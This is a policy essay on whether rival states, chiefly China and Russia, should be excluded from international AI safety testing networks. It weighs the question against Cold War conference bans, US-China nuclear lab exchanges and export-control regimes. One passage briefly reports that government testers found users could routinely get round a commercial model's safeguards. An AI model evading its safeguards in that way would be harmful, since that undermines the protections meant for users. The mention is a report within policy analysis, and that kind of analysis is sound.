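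The most innocent explanation for China's absence is that it had no safety institute to send. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, gave this as one of three guesses in *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). The others were that the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, and that Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina concluded that the "back story remains unclear".

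The lack of an AI safety institute can't fully explain why a rival was left out. Shortly before the first meeting, neither Kenya nor Australia had clearly said whether it would set one up, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The organisers evidently included countries they wanted, even if those countries had no institute.

American politicians also spoke as if the choice was political. AFP's *US to host global AI safety summit in San Francisco* (2024) quoted Raimondo, the commerce secretary, describing the work as coordination with "our allies and like-minded partners". Time reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said in a recorded message to the first meeting that China's Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road". Neither politician mentioned spying in these remarks. CSIS wanted the Network to extend American leadership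 in AI governance because the Network's work would mostly affect American companies. That goal would be a reason to exclude a competitor even if there were no risk of espionage.

Raimondo did not rule out inviting Chinese scientists. She was "still trying to figure out" which other scientists might come, she said in ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*. According to DigiChina, individual Chinese experts from institutions doing work similar to a safety institute's did join some of the meetings that November. When the Network started, therefore, China was not a member but was partly admitted through these experts.

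### Three joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities in its mission statement: research, common testing methods, shared ways to interpret the results, and help for countries with less expertise. Members promised to share results "as appropriate", which left each free to share nothing.

They have published three joint tests, most of them using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks.

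| Exercise | Led by | Models | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download | Three public benchmarks |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, also downloadable | Public benchmarks in up to ten languages, and a French cyber benchmark that was not public |
| Later in 2025 | Singapore, Britain | Unnamed models, some downloadable and some not | Public benchmarks, and new tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information |

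In the first exercise, three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems and got different scores. Singapore measured 89.9% and the United States 96.4%, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The institutes exchanged code and records of the model's answers, and traced the gap to differences in how their software read the answers and how long the answers could be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On a reading test, the American institute measured 82.7 and the British 73.3, mainly because the Americans had put more work into the instructions and told the model to reason step by step.

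If friendly institutes' scores on a school mathematics test can differ by more than six points, it is hard to interpret a rival's statement that its model passed a safety test. Chinese and foreign testers would also have to compare code before either could rely on the other's scores.

The second exercise tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Members wrote 6,000 translated prompts and had software grade the models' replies. People who knew the languages then found mistakes in the grading, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Mandarin was one of the ten languages, and Australia ran an extra set of tests in it. The Network could test models in China's main language without China's participation, though Chinese testers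 might have noticed more.

The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The better of two models behaved safely in about 57% of tasks in its best language, compared with a best result of around 99% in the earlier tests of conversation. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* cautions that the samples were small and the models were different. The AI models that graded the agents disagreed with human reviewers 23% to 28% of the time and were usually too lenient.

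The three exercises were studies of how to test models, and none was meant to decide whether a model was safe to release. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the full report on the third exercise, the members explained that the results themselves were not their main interest.

### Could China have taken part?

Chinese testers could have joined most of this published work without learning anything sensitive. They could already download the named models and most of the benchmarks, and the institutes published what they learned about method. The clearest exceptions are France's private cyber benchmark and the code and records that members exchanged while looking for errors. A Chinese participant would also have had regular contact with other countries' testers, who met weekly during the first exercise.

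More sensitive testing took place outside the Network. In the week of the San Francisco meeting, the American and British institutes released preliminary findings from their pre-launch test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its biological and cyber abilities and found that users could routinely get round its safeguards, Time reported. The Network's other eight members had no part in the test, so a Chinese seat would not have given Beijing access to it.

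Members also had very unequal roles in the joint tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, reviewed the records of all three exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. Kenya designed new tasks on fraud and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore, which led that part of it, ran them and scored the results with its own tools. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles.

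A Chinese institute could have had a similar role, translating prompts and checking answers in Mandarin without access to anyone's test systems. Security officials might have accepted that arrangement, but Beijing probably would not have accepted it for long. Chinese institutions run their own tests for extreme risks and would have had good reason to ask why they were only translating.

China's presence could still have slowed the work or ended it. The members produced their first results before they formally met, which would have been difficult if they had needed to negotiate with Beijing over who could see what. American politicians might also have refused to fund a body with a Chinese member. Members may have told each other things in private that they left out of the reports. Exclusion probably made the Network easier to start, but there is little sign in its published work that it succeeded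 because of secrecy.

### The Network in late 2026

Although the Network left China out, the United States, its first chair, soon became a less certain partner after a change of government in Washington. It did not take part in the third exercise. Funders announced $11 million for research on AI-generated content at the launch, but $3.8 million of the American commitment was due to come through the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration then largely gutted, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.

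In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the group's name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain is its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States remains a member. Its renamed institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), hosted the meeting and promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions (CAISI, 2026).

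The members have since agreed on some principles, such as stating an evaluation's purpose before starting it and describing the methods well enough for others to repeat it. They had not settled how much evaluators should reveal about dangerous abilities, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Canada's institute later suggested that evaluators be open about their aims and methods, but not about test material on cyberattacks or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, or about ways to bypass a model's safeguards.

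When the Network met in Seoul in 2026, it still had its ten original members. It had just completed its first guide to good practice, which covers how to choose benchmarks, compare results and draw out a model's abilities (UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). The guide is public, so Chinese testers can use it too, but China has no say in the next one.

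Joint testing has slowed, at least in public. In November 2026, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues still counted only the three published exercises. Smaller groups have continued some of the work. Singapore and South Korea followed up the third exercise by testing whether agents leak private data during 12 routine office tasks (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026).

### China's counterpart to the institutes

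Some of China's leading AI experts wanted a safety institute as soon as Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, describe a slow process in which several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role. In September, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the UN that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". This is the literal translation of the Chinese name of CnAISDA, which debuted five months later alongside the Paris summit.

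The competition supports the guess that China was simply slow. CnAISDA's structure also avoids choosing a winner, because it is a coalition of eight existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University, whose address and phone number it uses, and Peking University

- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute

- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences

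- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

CCID is the surprising member of CnAISDA. It had done little international work on AI, and another part of it serves the military industry, for example by helping to turn military-civilian innovations into products. The Beijing Academy, another member, is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. A security service asked to approve CnAISDA as a partner would obviously have questions about both organizations.

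CnAISDA mainly represents China in meetings with foreign institutes, and it also advises the Chinese government. Some of its members test AI models, but it did not appear to do so itself. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Its website was only in English, which suggests a foreign audience. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who promoted the launch, said that it had government support, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear.

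China has not joined the Network, and there is no public sign that the two have run a joint test. Individual members have had contact with Chinese organisations. Before mid-2025, Britain's institute had approached some of them, and Singapore had worked with the Beijing Academy on finding weaknesses in AI systems. Such contacts give China some of the benefits of membership and let Singapore cooperate without asking the other nine members to agree.

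China had set up a body, CnAISDA, that could apply for a seat in the Network. CnAISDA is hard to describe as a rival to the Network, because its launch document called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance, for safety institutes around the world to share their methods, and for warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe.

### The organisation in Shanghai

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a more plausible rival. According to *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026), China proposed it in July 2025, and governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

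Twenty-nine countries, including China, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) and Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Neither lists all of them. Besides China, Xinhua identified Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, none of which belongs to the International Network. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presented the organization as an achievement of mankind, but its founders are only about 15% of the UN's 193 member states.

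WAICO's stated aims are broad and include promoting cooperation and global governance, and keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair". At a conference in Shanghai the day after the agreement was signed, Xi called WAICO an answer to the call of the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. He also offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, according to *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), from the Greek technology news site InfoCom. The Network's work on how to test models is quite different, so a country could reasonably want to belong to both.

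### Did exclusion produce them?

One argument is that exclusion led the rival to build its own forum, because a government that cannot influence a forum from inside has a reason to start another, where it can write the rules and invite friendly governments. The dates only partly support this argument.

| Date | Other governments | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | | Plans to "actively participate" in global AI governance |
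| October 2023 | Britain has invited China to Bletchley | Proposes its Global AI Governance Initiative |
| November 2023 | Britain and the United States announce safety institutes | Attends Bletchley |
| May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU agree on a network | Absent from the agreement |
| September 2024 | Washington announces the members | Zeng's slide names a Chinese network |
| November 2024 | The Network meets in San Francisco | Sends no official delegation, though some experts attend |
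| February 2025 | | Launches CnAISDA |
| July 2025 | | Proposes WAICO |
| July 2026 | | Signs WAICO's agreement with 28 other countries |

CnAISDA launched publicly less than three months after the San Francisco meeting, but work on it was under way well before then. The Seoul agreement of May 2024 came early enough to have encouraged it, but so did the institutes in London and Washington, and China would probably have wanted its own even if it had been included in Seoul. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. On that reading, exclusion led China to create a body that others could admit.

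WAICO came later, so exclusion had more time to influence it. But the idea of a Chinese plan for governing AI is older than the Network. Xi's 2023 initiative appeared after China had been invited to Bletchley, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called WAICO a "natural development" of that initiative. Guterres may have been speaking politely as a guest at the ceremony, and Xinhua chose the quotation, but the initiative did come first.

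China had other motives too, including influence among developing countries and the prestige of a headquarters in Shanghai. In his speech, Xi also objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI. InfoCom linked his remarks to US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Those restrictions began years before the Network existed, and they have cost Chinese companies far more than exclusion from a group that compares test methods.

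Including China elsewhere did not prevent WAICO either. China had been invited to every AI summit and has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, yet it still wanted a new organisation. Indonesia, Laos and Pakistan were also outside the Network, and a seat for China would not have helped them. If members want to make WAICO less attractive, admitting more developing countries might help more than admitting China. Before the first meeting, CSIS suggested that the Network bring in developing countries' perspectives early, though it also worried that a larger group would be slower.

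China's exclusion from the Network therefore looks like a contributing cause at most. It gave Chinese diplomats a good argument that a handful of mostly rich countries were setting the methods for everyone, and it may have affected the timing. There is little reason to think a Chinese seat would have stopped either body from forming.

### Russia and the military AI summit

Hosts have left out Russia as well as China. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on responsible AI in the military domain, in The Hague, and invited China but not Russia. The obvious explanation is Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which had begun a year earlier. Most of the other guests would have found it hard to accept a Russian delegation discussing the responsible use of weapons. Espionage does not seem to have been the main issue, although the Dutch had caught Russian officers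 trying to hack an organisation in the same city in 2018.

About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short, non-binding call to action. Russia's absence did not stop the other two large military powers from supporting the same text, and may have made the meeting easier to hold. It also meant that the text lacked Russia's support while Russia was fighting a war in which both sides were using increasingly autonomous drones.

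In December 2024, Russia and North Korea were the only states to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, which the two hosts of the summit had promoted. Leaving Russia out of the summit may not explain its vote. Russia had resisted new rules on autonomous weapons at the UN for years before the meeting in The Hague, so it might well have voted the same way after attending. China attended that meeting but still declined to endorse the more detailed document at the next summit in Seoul.

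## Scientific meetings and exchanges closed to rival nationals

The United States excluded rival countries' scientists from meetings and laboratories for security reasons decades before the first AI summit. Most of these scientists were not officials, and most of the meetings dealt with a technology the United States wanted to protect rather than a danger it shared with its rivals. These cases are still useful because enough time has passed to see what the bans achieved.

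### Bubble memory, 1980

In 1980 the American Vacuum Society (AVS) organised an international conference on magnetic bubble memory, a type of computer data storage. Five days before it opened, the US Commerce Department told the organisers that describing technical data to a foreigner counted as exporting it, even within the United States. Every presentation might therefore need an export licence. Anyone who went ahead without one risked a heavy fine and up to ten years in prison, according to a later *Physics Today* report, *FBI upsets AVS by arresting East German at meeting*.

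The AVS quickly withdrew its invitations to scientists from the Soviet Union, Hungary, Poland and China. Other foreigners could attend if they signed a promise not to "re-export" what they learned. The government had acted because of how it read the export rules, not because it suspected a particular guest.

The society then tried to get the rule changed to exempt anything said at a meeting open to the public. It argued that companies already kept their manufacturing methods secret for commercial reasons and that other useful results soon appeared in print. John Vossen, a former AVS president, told Physics Today that meetings would "just dry up" if societies had to act as "cops and censors".

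The Commerce Department considered a meeting open if anyone could attend and the material had been or would be published. Later in 1980, FBI agents questioned the organisers of another AVS meeting about whether it qualified. It went ahead because the society happened to be publishing the proceedings. Most working groups of AI testers would meet neither condition, so a government has a much better case for controlling who attends them.

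In November 1983, the FBI arrested Alfred Zehe, an East German physicist teaching in Mexico, at an AVS meeting in Boston. Prosecutors said he had been evaluating classified US Navy documents for East German intelligence. He had received the documents from a Navy employee who was secretly working with the FBI, and the two had met away from the conference. Zehe at first pleaded not guilty, then changed his plea to guilty in 1985. The society's president, John Arthur, said that nobody at the Boston meeting was discussing classified information and that anyone who paid the fee could attend.

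### Optics in San Diego, 1982

In August 1982 the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers held a conference in San Diego on laser communications and infrared optics. The night before it opened, the Commerce Department warned the organisers by telegram that some papers might break export rules. The next morning, Defense Department representatives called speakers to a hotel room and asked each whether a defence agency had paid for the work and whether the paper had clearance. One engineer said nobody had asked for papers to be withdrawn, but the possible penalties were frightening enough.

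Speakers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers at the San Diego meeting, according to Physics Today's *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology*. A National Academies list gives a lower count, about 100 of 700. President Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, called the incident "unfortunate and ill-timed". By February 1983 it appeared that many of the papers would be cleared and published in the proceedings, Physics Today reported. Soviet engineers would then be able to read them a few months late, but attendees had already missed the chance to discuss them at the meeting.

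In San Diego the government restricted papers rather than people, so the case is closest to an AI forum that admits a rival but limits what the rival's delegates receive. Much of the damage came from the timing. A host that reviewed papers a month ahead could remove the few sensitive ones without frightening the other presenters.

Early review did not always work, though. About four months before a meeting in New Orleans in February 1983, the organisers sent the US Army a paper on using optical fibres in missiles. The Army labelled it sensitive, and the author withdrew it. The other speakers in the session then withdrew their papers, and the organisers cancelled the session. Hughes Aircraft had a fibre-optic system with a possible use in anti-tank missiles on display in the nearby exhibition hall throughout the meeting, and the Army did not complain.

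Organisers later split their programmes or closed whole meetings to foreigners. In 1985 the Pentagon restricted about 30 papers at another optics meeting, in Washington. Speakers could not present some papers at all, and could present the others only if foreign citizens left the room, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Putting Science in the Dark*. This partial admission was crude because it treated British physicists the same as Soviet ones.

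### What the Corson panel found

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, set up a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to examine how much technology was leaking to the Soviet Union through open science. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), accepted that the Soviet Union was acquiring much American technology, some of it directly useful to its armed forces. But the panel concluded that universities and open scientific contact were the source of "very little" of the problem.

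The National Academies noted that the panel had access to secret intelligence and produced a classified version of part of its work. The panel examined cases in which the United States had lost technology critical to its security, and was shown "no documented examples" of losses that resulted directly from open scientific communication. The more damaging losses came from legal purchases of equipment, espionage (particularly outside the United States), illegal trade, and resale through other countries.

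It also gave reasons why the Soviet armed forces would gain little from conferences in the short term. Soviet weapons designers were conservative and slow to adopt new science. Secrecy inside the Soviet system also made it hard for researchers to pass on what they had learned abroad to designers who could use it.

The panel reported that Moscow gave intelligence assignments to some participants in exchange programmes, and that some visitors had gone well beyond their agreed fields of study. It also warned that a lack of documented losses did not show a lack of Soviet intent. *Controls on Sensitive Research* reports that the Pentagon went further, claiming that the Soviet commission in charge of weapons development had identified scientific conferences in advance as valuable sources. The panel and the Pentagon could both be right, since the commission may have valued conferences highly but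 learned little there that helped it build weapons.

The panel's conclusion also deserves some caution because many of the people it consulted belonged to universities, which had an interest in keeping science open. Cornell itself had recently withdrawn an invitation to an eastern European engineer because the Commerce Department wanted a guarantee that he would learn only what was already public. But the panel, unlike its critics in the universities, had seen the secret evidence, so its finding carries more weight than their protests.

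The most useful part of the report for an AI forum is its distinction between scientific results and know-how, the practical skill of making something work. According to the National Academies, people rarely pass on know-how effectively in writing or short conversations. A visitor acquires it by working in a laboratory for months. The panel therefore worried more about long research placements than about conferences.

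It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

- It is developing quickly, and little time passes between basic science and practical use.

- It has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production methods.

- Obtaining it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.

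- The United States is the only source, or any other source is a friendly country with equally secure controls.

A definition of an AI incident meets none of these conditions. A new way to draw out a model's hidden abilities could meet the first three and would meet the last if no Chinese laboratory had found it yet. Much of what safety institutes have published would fail the last condition because anyone can read it.

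Two of the panel's reassurances are weaker for AI. An engineer at an AI company can try an idea within hours of hearing it, while a Soviet missile designer might have waited years. Some AI know-how also fits into a single sentence, such as the instruction to "think step by step". Training a frontier model from scratch is more like the work the panel had in mind, and nobody could learn to do it at a two-day meeting.

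### American and Chinese nuclear laboratories

The closest precedent for AI safety talks is the cooperation between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories in the 1990s. People who worked on their governments' most sensitive technology came together to deal with a shared danger, the theft or misuse of nuclear material. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is a participant's account. Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and helped start the programme, so he is partly defending his own work.

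China's weapons scientists also wanted to cooperate on basic physics, but the State Department limited the programme to arms control and nuclear security, and officials from six parts of the government supervised it. Joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998, the two sides spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing demonstrating how to guard and track nuclear material.

Both sides were also collecting intelligence. When Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site in the early 1980s, he took home pieces of rock for his old colleagues to analyse. Three of the five Americans who visited in 1990 worked in intelligence analysis. Hecker believes their Chinese hosts knew that only two of the five were full weapons scientists.

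Events outside the programme led to its end. In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an advanced American warhead. In 1998 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, originally set up to investigate the transfer of satellite and missile technology, began investigating the leak. The committee alleged that China was using the scientific exchanges to steal nuclear secrets, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

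A damage assessment by US intelligence agencies found that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this had "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2000). A review panel under Admiral David Jeremiah thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones.

Nobody has shown publicly that the exchanges were to blame. The formal programme ran from 1995 to 1998, so it is very unlikely to have supplied secrets that the informant already had in 1995. But Chinese scientists had been visiting the laboratories since the 1970s, and an earlier visit could have helped. The FBI's main suspect, the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, pleaded guilty to mishandling restricted information, but prosecutors never charged him with spying. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) at Stanford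 disputed much of the Cox report. Hecker quotes them as finding that some of the report's important facts were wrong and a number of its conclusions unwarranted.

Jeremiah's panel recommended a separate assessment of the value of the laboratories' foreign contacts, noting that these contacts could help with safety and non-proliferation, but Congress was not receptive. Richard Shelby, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted a "tourniquet" on visits by foreign scientists. The Arms Control Association warned that this could also cut off cooperation with Russia on nuclear security.

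American agencies discouraged further contact with China's laboratories, and the Chinese government broke off all contact with American laboratories. Hu Side, a former head of China's weapons laboratory, later told Hecker that the Cox report had hurt Chinese scientists too. The Chinese public believed the scientists had stolen their achievements, and some scientists felt that even friends and family now looked down on them.

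Hu was willing to resume cooperation by January 2004, but the general in charge of the weapons programme wanted a letter from Washington stating that the earlier work had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, the American official responsible, could get agreement on "legal" but not on "beneficial". Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration would put both words in writing, and the programme never restarted. A government can evidently end an exchange in weeks and later be unable to restart it because the other side wants an apology.

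### What the break cost

The main loss was the direct link to China's weapons laboratories. Di Capua (1999), of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* that the exchange had only just begun to produce results. The two sides had started to discuss the safety of nuclear weapons and ways to verify a test ban. In 1994 Hecker's team suspected that Chinese warheads lacked a basic protection, a design that prevents a nuclear explosion if an accident sets off the conventional explosive at one point. China made some safety improvements by itself, testing a less sensitive explosive in 1996, but the Americans lost their chance to find out how much progress it had made.

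Security cooperation with China's civilian institutes survived. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved the protection of 11 facilities holding radioactive material. They later worked together on a nuclear security training centre, which opened in Beijing in 2016. Hecker believes some of these practices spread to the military sites, but says he is not sure how much, because direct contact with those sites had ended.

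Unofficial talks also survived. After Hecker moved to Stanford University in 2005, he worked with many of the same Chinese weapons scientists in workshops on nuclear terrorism. They at first saw this threat as a foreign problem, and he says it took several visits to persuade them otherwise. The workshops could not, however, give Americans access to military sites.

China had also been cooperating with Russia's weapons laboratories since about 1992, and that cooperation was continuing in 2020, according to a Chinese letter from that year. Hecker reviewed Russian sources and found many scientific topics relevant to weapons, but few references to the security and safety work that the US government cared about. Ending the American programme therefore left China with foreign help on weapons science and less help on safety.

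Hecker's account also contains the best argument against the exchanges. He writes that China was less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories trained people, ran experiments and checked their computer codes. China then rebuilt its own weapons laboratory along similar lines. He presents this as evidence that China's success did not come simply from theft, but a security official could conclude that friendly visits had helped a rival build better weapons. Chinese students and scientists returning from American universities taught the same lessons, so ending the laboratory visits did not stop those lessons from spreading.

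For AI, this suggests that a rival may learn more from how a safety institute works than from any test result the institute shares. That would be welcome if the rival used the lessons to set up a competent safety institute, but less welcome if it used them to run a better AI company.

The case applies best to a technical network or the planned US-China exchange on testing. Nuclear security had one advantage as a subject for exchange, because guards, locks and inventories reveal little about how a warhead works. Even so, Washington was inconsistent about what it shared. It had shared its early warhead locks, called permissive action links, with the Soviet Union, but when Agnew brought back a Chinese request for the same help, officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

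### The Kepler conference, 2013

In 2011 Congress adopted the Wolf Amendment, a provision by Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman and fierce critic of Beijing. It barred NASA from spending money to work "bilaterally in any way with China or any Chinese-owned company", or to host official Chinese visitors, according to International Business Times' *Houston, We Have A Problem*.

In March 2013, authorities arrested a Chinese contractor at a NASA research centre as he tried to leave the country. Physics Today's *Ban on US China space program ties means missed opportunities for NASA* reported that they found no sensitive information on his computer or other devices. At Wolf's urging, NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, nevertheless stopped issuing new passes to people from certain countries while the agency reviewed its background checks. The policy covered citizens of eight nations, according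 to Physics Today's *NASA will let banned Chinese scientists reapply for conference* (2013).

That September, NASA's Ames Research Center in California turned away six Chinese scientists who had registered for a conference on the Kepler space telescope, which searches for planets around other stars. SpaceRef's *Second Kepler Science Conference Statement from the Science Organizing Committee* says the scientific organisers learned of this only while finishing the agenda.

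Several prominent American astronomers announced a boycott. *NASA ban on Chinese scientists 'inaccurate'* (Sheridan, 2013) quotes Geoff Marcy of the University of California, Berkeley, as saying the meeting was about planets "trillions of miles away, with no national security implications". Debra Fischer of Yale threatened to withdraw her whole team because NASA had refused one team member, the Chinese researcher Ji Wang. The Chinese government called the ban discriminatory.

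Wolf then said NASA had misread his law. In a letter to Bolden on 8 October, quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Wolf Shirks Responsibility for Effects of China Ban*, he wrote that it "primarily restricts bilateral, not multilateral, meetings". Bolden blamed "mid-level managers" at Ames. After a government shutdown ended, NASA reversed the decision, and on 21 October an organiser said the six could register, Sheridan reported. The astronomers called off their boycott.

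Ames had apparently combined a law that did not cover these scientists with a moratorium that no longer applied. Wolf was partly responsible for the mistake, since he had repeatedly criticised Ames for letting Chinese nationals work there or attend conferences, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Wolf Disputes Effect of Law on Chinese Participation in Kepler Conference*. Managers who expect trouble for wrongly admitting one person, but none for turning six away, will usually exclude all six.

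The law distinguished officials from other scientists. Physics World's *Astronomers call off boycott of NASA conference* reported that NASA's new position still excluded anyone acting as an official representative of the Chinese government. The astronomers ended their boycott anyway, because they had been defending colleagues and students rather than Chinese diplomats. The host of an AI forum could therefore probably exclude officials without facing a boycott by scientists, provided its staff applied the rule only to officials. A boycott over AI would also be harder to organise, because nobody could claim that AI had no bearing on national security.

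### Huawei's reviewers, 2019

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Huawei and 68 of its affiliates by putting them on its Entity List. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international engineering society based in New York, concluded that the rules also affected its journals. It barred Huawei employees from editing or reviewing papers, though they could still submit papers and attend public conferences.

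Chinese scientists protested strongly, the South China Morning Post reported. The IEEE asked the Commerce Department whether the export rules applied to its publishing, and learned that they did not. On 2 June it replaced its 22 May guidance and let the Huawei reviewers return. It said its only motive was to protect its volunteers and members from legal risk, according to RICentral's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*.

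Like the AVS in 1980, the IEEE had acted because it was afraid of breaking a government rule. This time the organisation got a clear answer within days. The engineers were back before the ban could have done much damage to the journals, though the harm to trust is harder to measure.

Huawei's engineers were company employees reviewing papers meant for publication, so the episode is weak evidence about officials or secret test results. The limits that remained are more relevant. In its revised statement, the IEEE (2019) said that the export rules can cover an email or a conversation, but exempt conferences open to the interested public. Huawei staff could join technical email discussions only if these were open or had a public archive. The IEEE advised people to ask a lawyer about private conversations.

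Many sessions of an AI safety forum are private conversations of this kind. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a CnAISDA member, is on the Entity List too. An American company's engineer might therefore need an export licence to discuss unpublished test methods with the academy's staff in a closed session, even if the host government had invited them both. Hosts would have to settle the licensing question with the Commerce Department before sending invitations, preferably more than five days before the meeting.

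## Intergovernmental bodies that kept or removed a rival

When governments catch a rival's officials spying at an international body, they usually expel the officials but let the state keep its seat. In October 2021 NATO expelled eight members of Russia's mission to its Brussels headquarters as undeclared intelligence officers and halved the mission's maximum size to ten. Russia responded by closing the mission. In February 2022 the United States accused 12 Russian diplomats at the UN of espionage and ordered them home. Russia kept its seat on the Security Council, which the United States had no power to take away.

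Members have sometimes suspended or expelled a whole state, but they gave other reasons.

| Body | Year | What members did | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| G8 | 2014 | Stopped meeting with Russia | Annexation of Crimea |
| OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog | 2021 | Suspended Syria's vote | Use of chemical weapons |
| Council of Europe | 2022 | Expelled Russia | Invasion of Ukraine |
| UN Human Rights Council | 2022 | Suspended Russia | Reports of grave abuses in Ukraine |
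| Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering | 2023 | Suspended Russia | Invasion of Ukraine |

The FATF came closest to citing espionage. Business Standard (2023) reported that it also expressed concern about malicious cyber activity from Russia and Russian arms trading with countries under UN sanctions. These precedents are therefore better evidence of the downsides of removing a rival than of how well removal works against spies.

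### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom, a Western committee founded in 1949, existed to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc, so Soviet membership would have defeated its purpose. Members kept common lists of embargoed goods, and any of them could veto another's request to make an exception.

Excluding the Soviet Union from CoCom did not stop it from buying embargoed goods. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba sold it machine tools for making submarine propellers, with computer controls from Norway's Kongsberg. Japan and Norway were both CoCom members, but the committee relied on their customs officers to enforce the embargo, and the exporters had misdescribed the machines.

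After the Cold War, CoCom's 17 members replaced it with a group that included Russia, their former target. Members agreed on the new group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in December 1995. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, by the American nuclear security organisation NTI, connects the change with an effort to remove obstacles to Russia's trade in high technology.

In June 1995 Russia privately promised Washington that it would sign no new arms contracts with Iran, which cleared the way for it to join the group. It withdrew the promise in 2000, when it was already a member. An offer of membership can evidently win a concession from a rival, but the concession is hard to enforce once the rival has joined.

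Wassenaar members gave up the veto over each other's sales, so each government decides for itself what to license. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* reports that some members of the US Congress soon doubted that such a group could coordinate controls effectively. Every member still has a veto over the common lists of goods that need a licence, so Russia and Ukraine, both among the 42 members, can block each other's proposals.

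### What Russia has blocked

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on no significant additions to its control lists in 2023 or 2024, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Are new US export controls rules on chips and other critical tech*. Proposals to control quantum computers and 3D printers for metal failed. The Bulletin attributes this to Russia protecting its own access to new technology.

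Wassenaar's discussions are confidential, so outsiders depend on what other members tell them. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) said only that Russia "is reported" to have blocked important controls, citing testimony to the US Senate. The European Commission (2025) then plainly blamed Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported in 2026 that Russia was also vetoing new items in the groups that control nuclear and missile exports.

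Russia is only one cause of delay. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* says that adding a technology can take up to three years, partly because the full membership meets only once a year.

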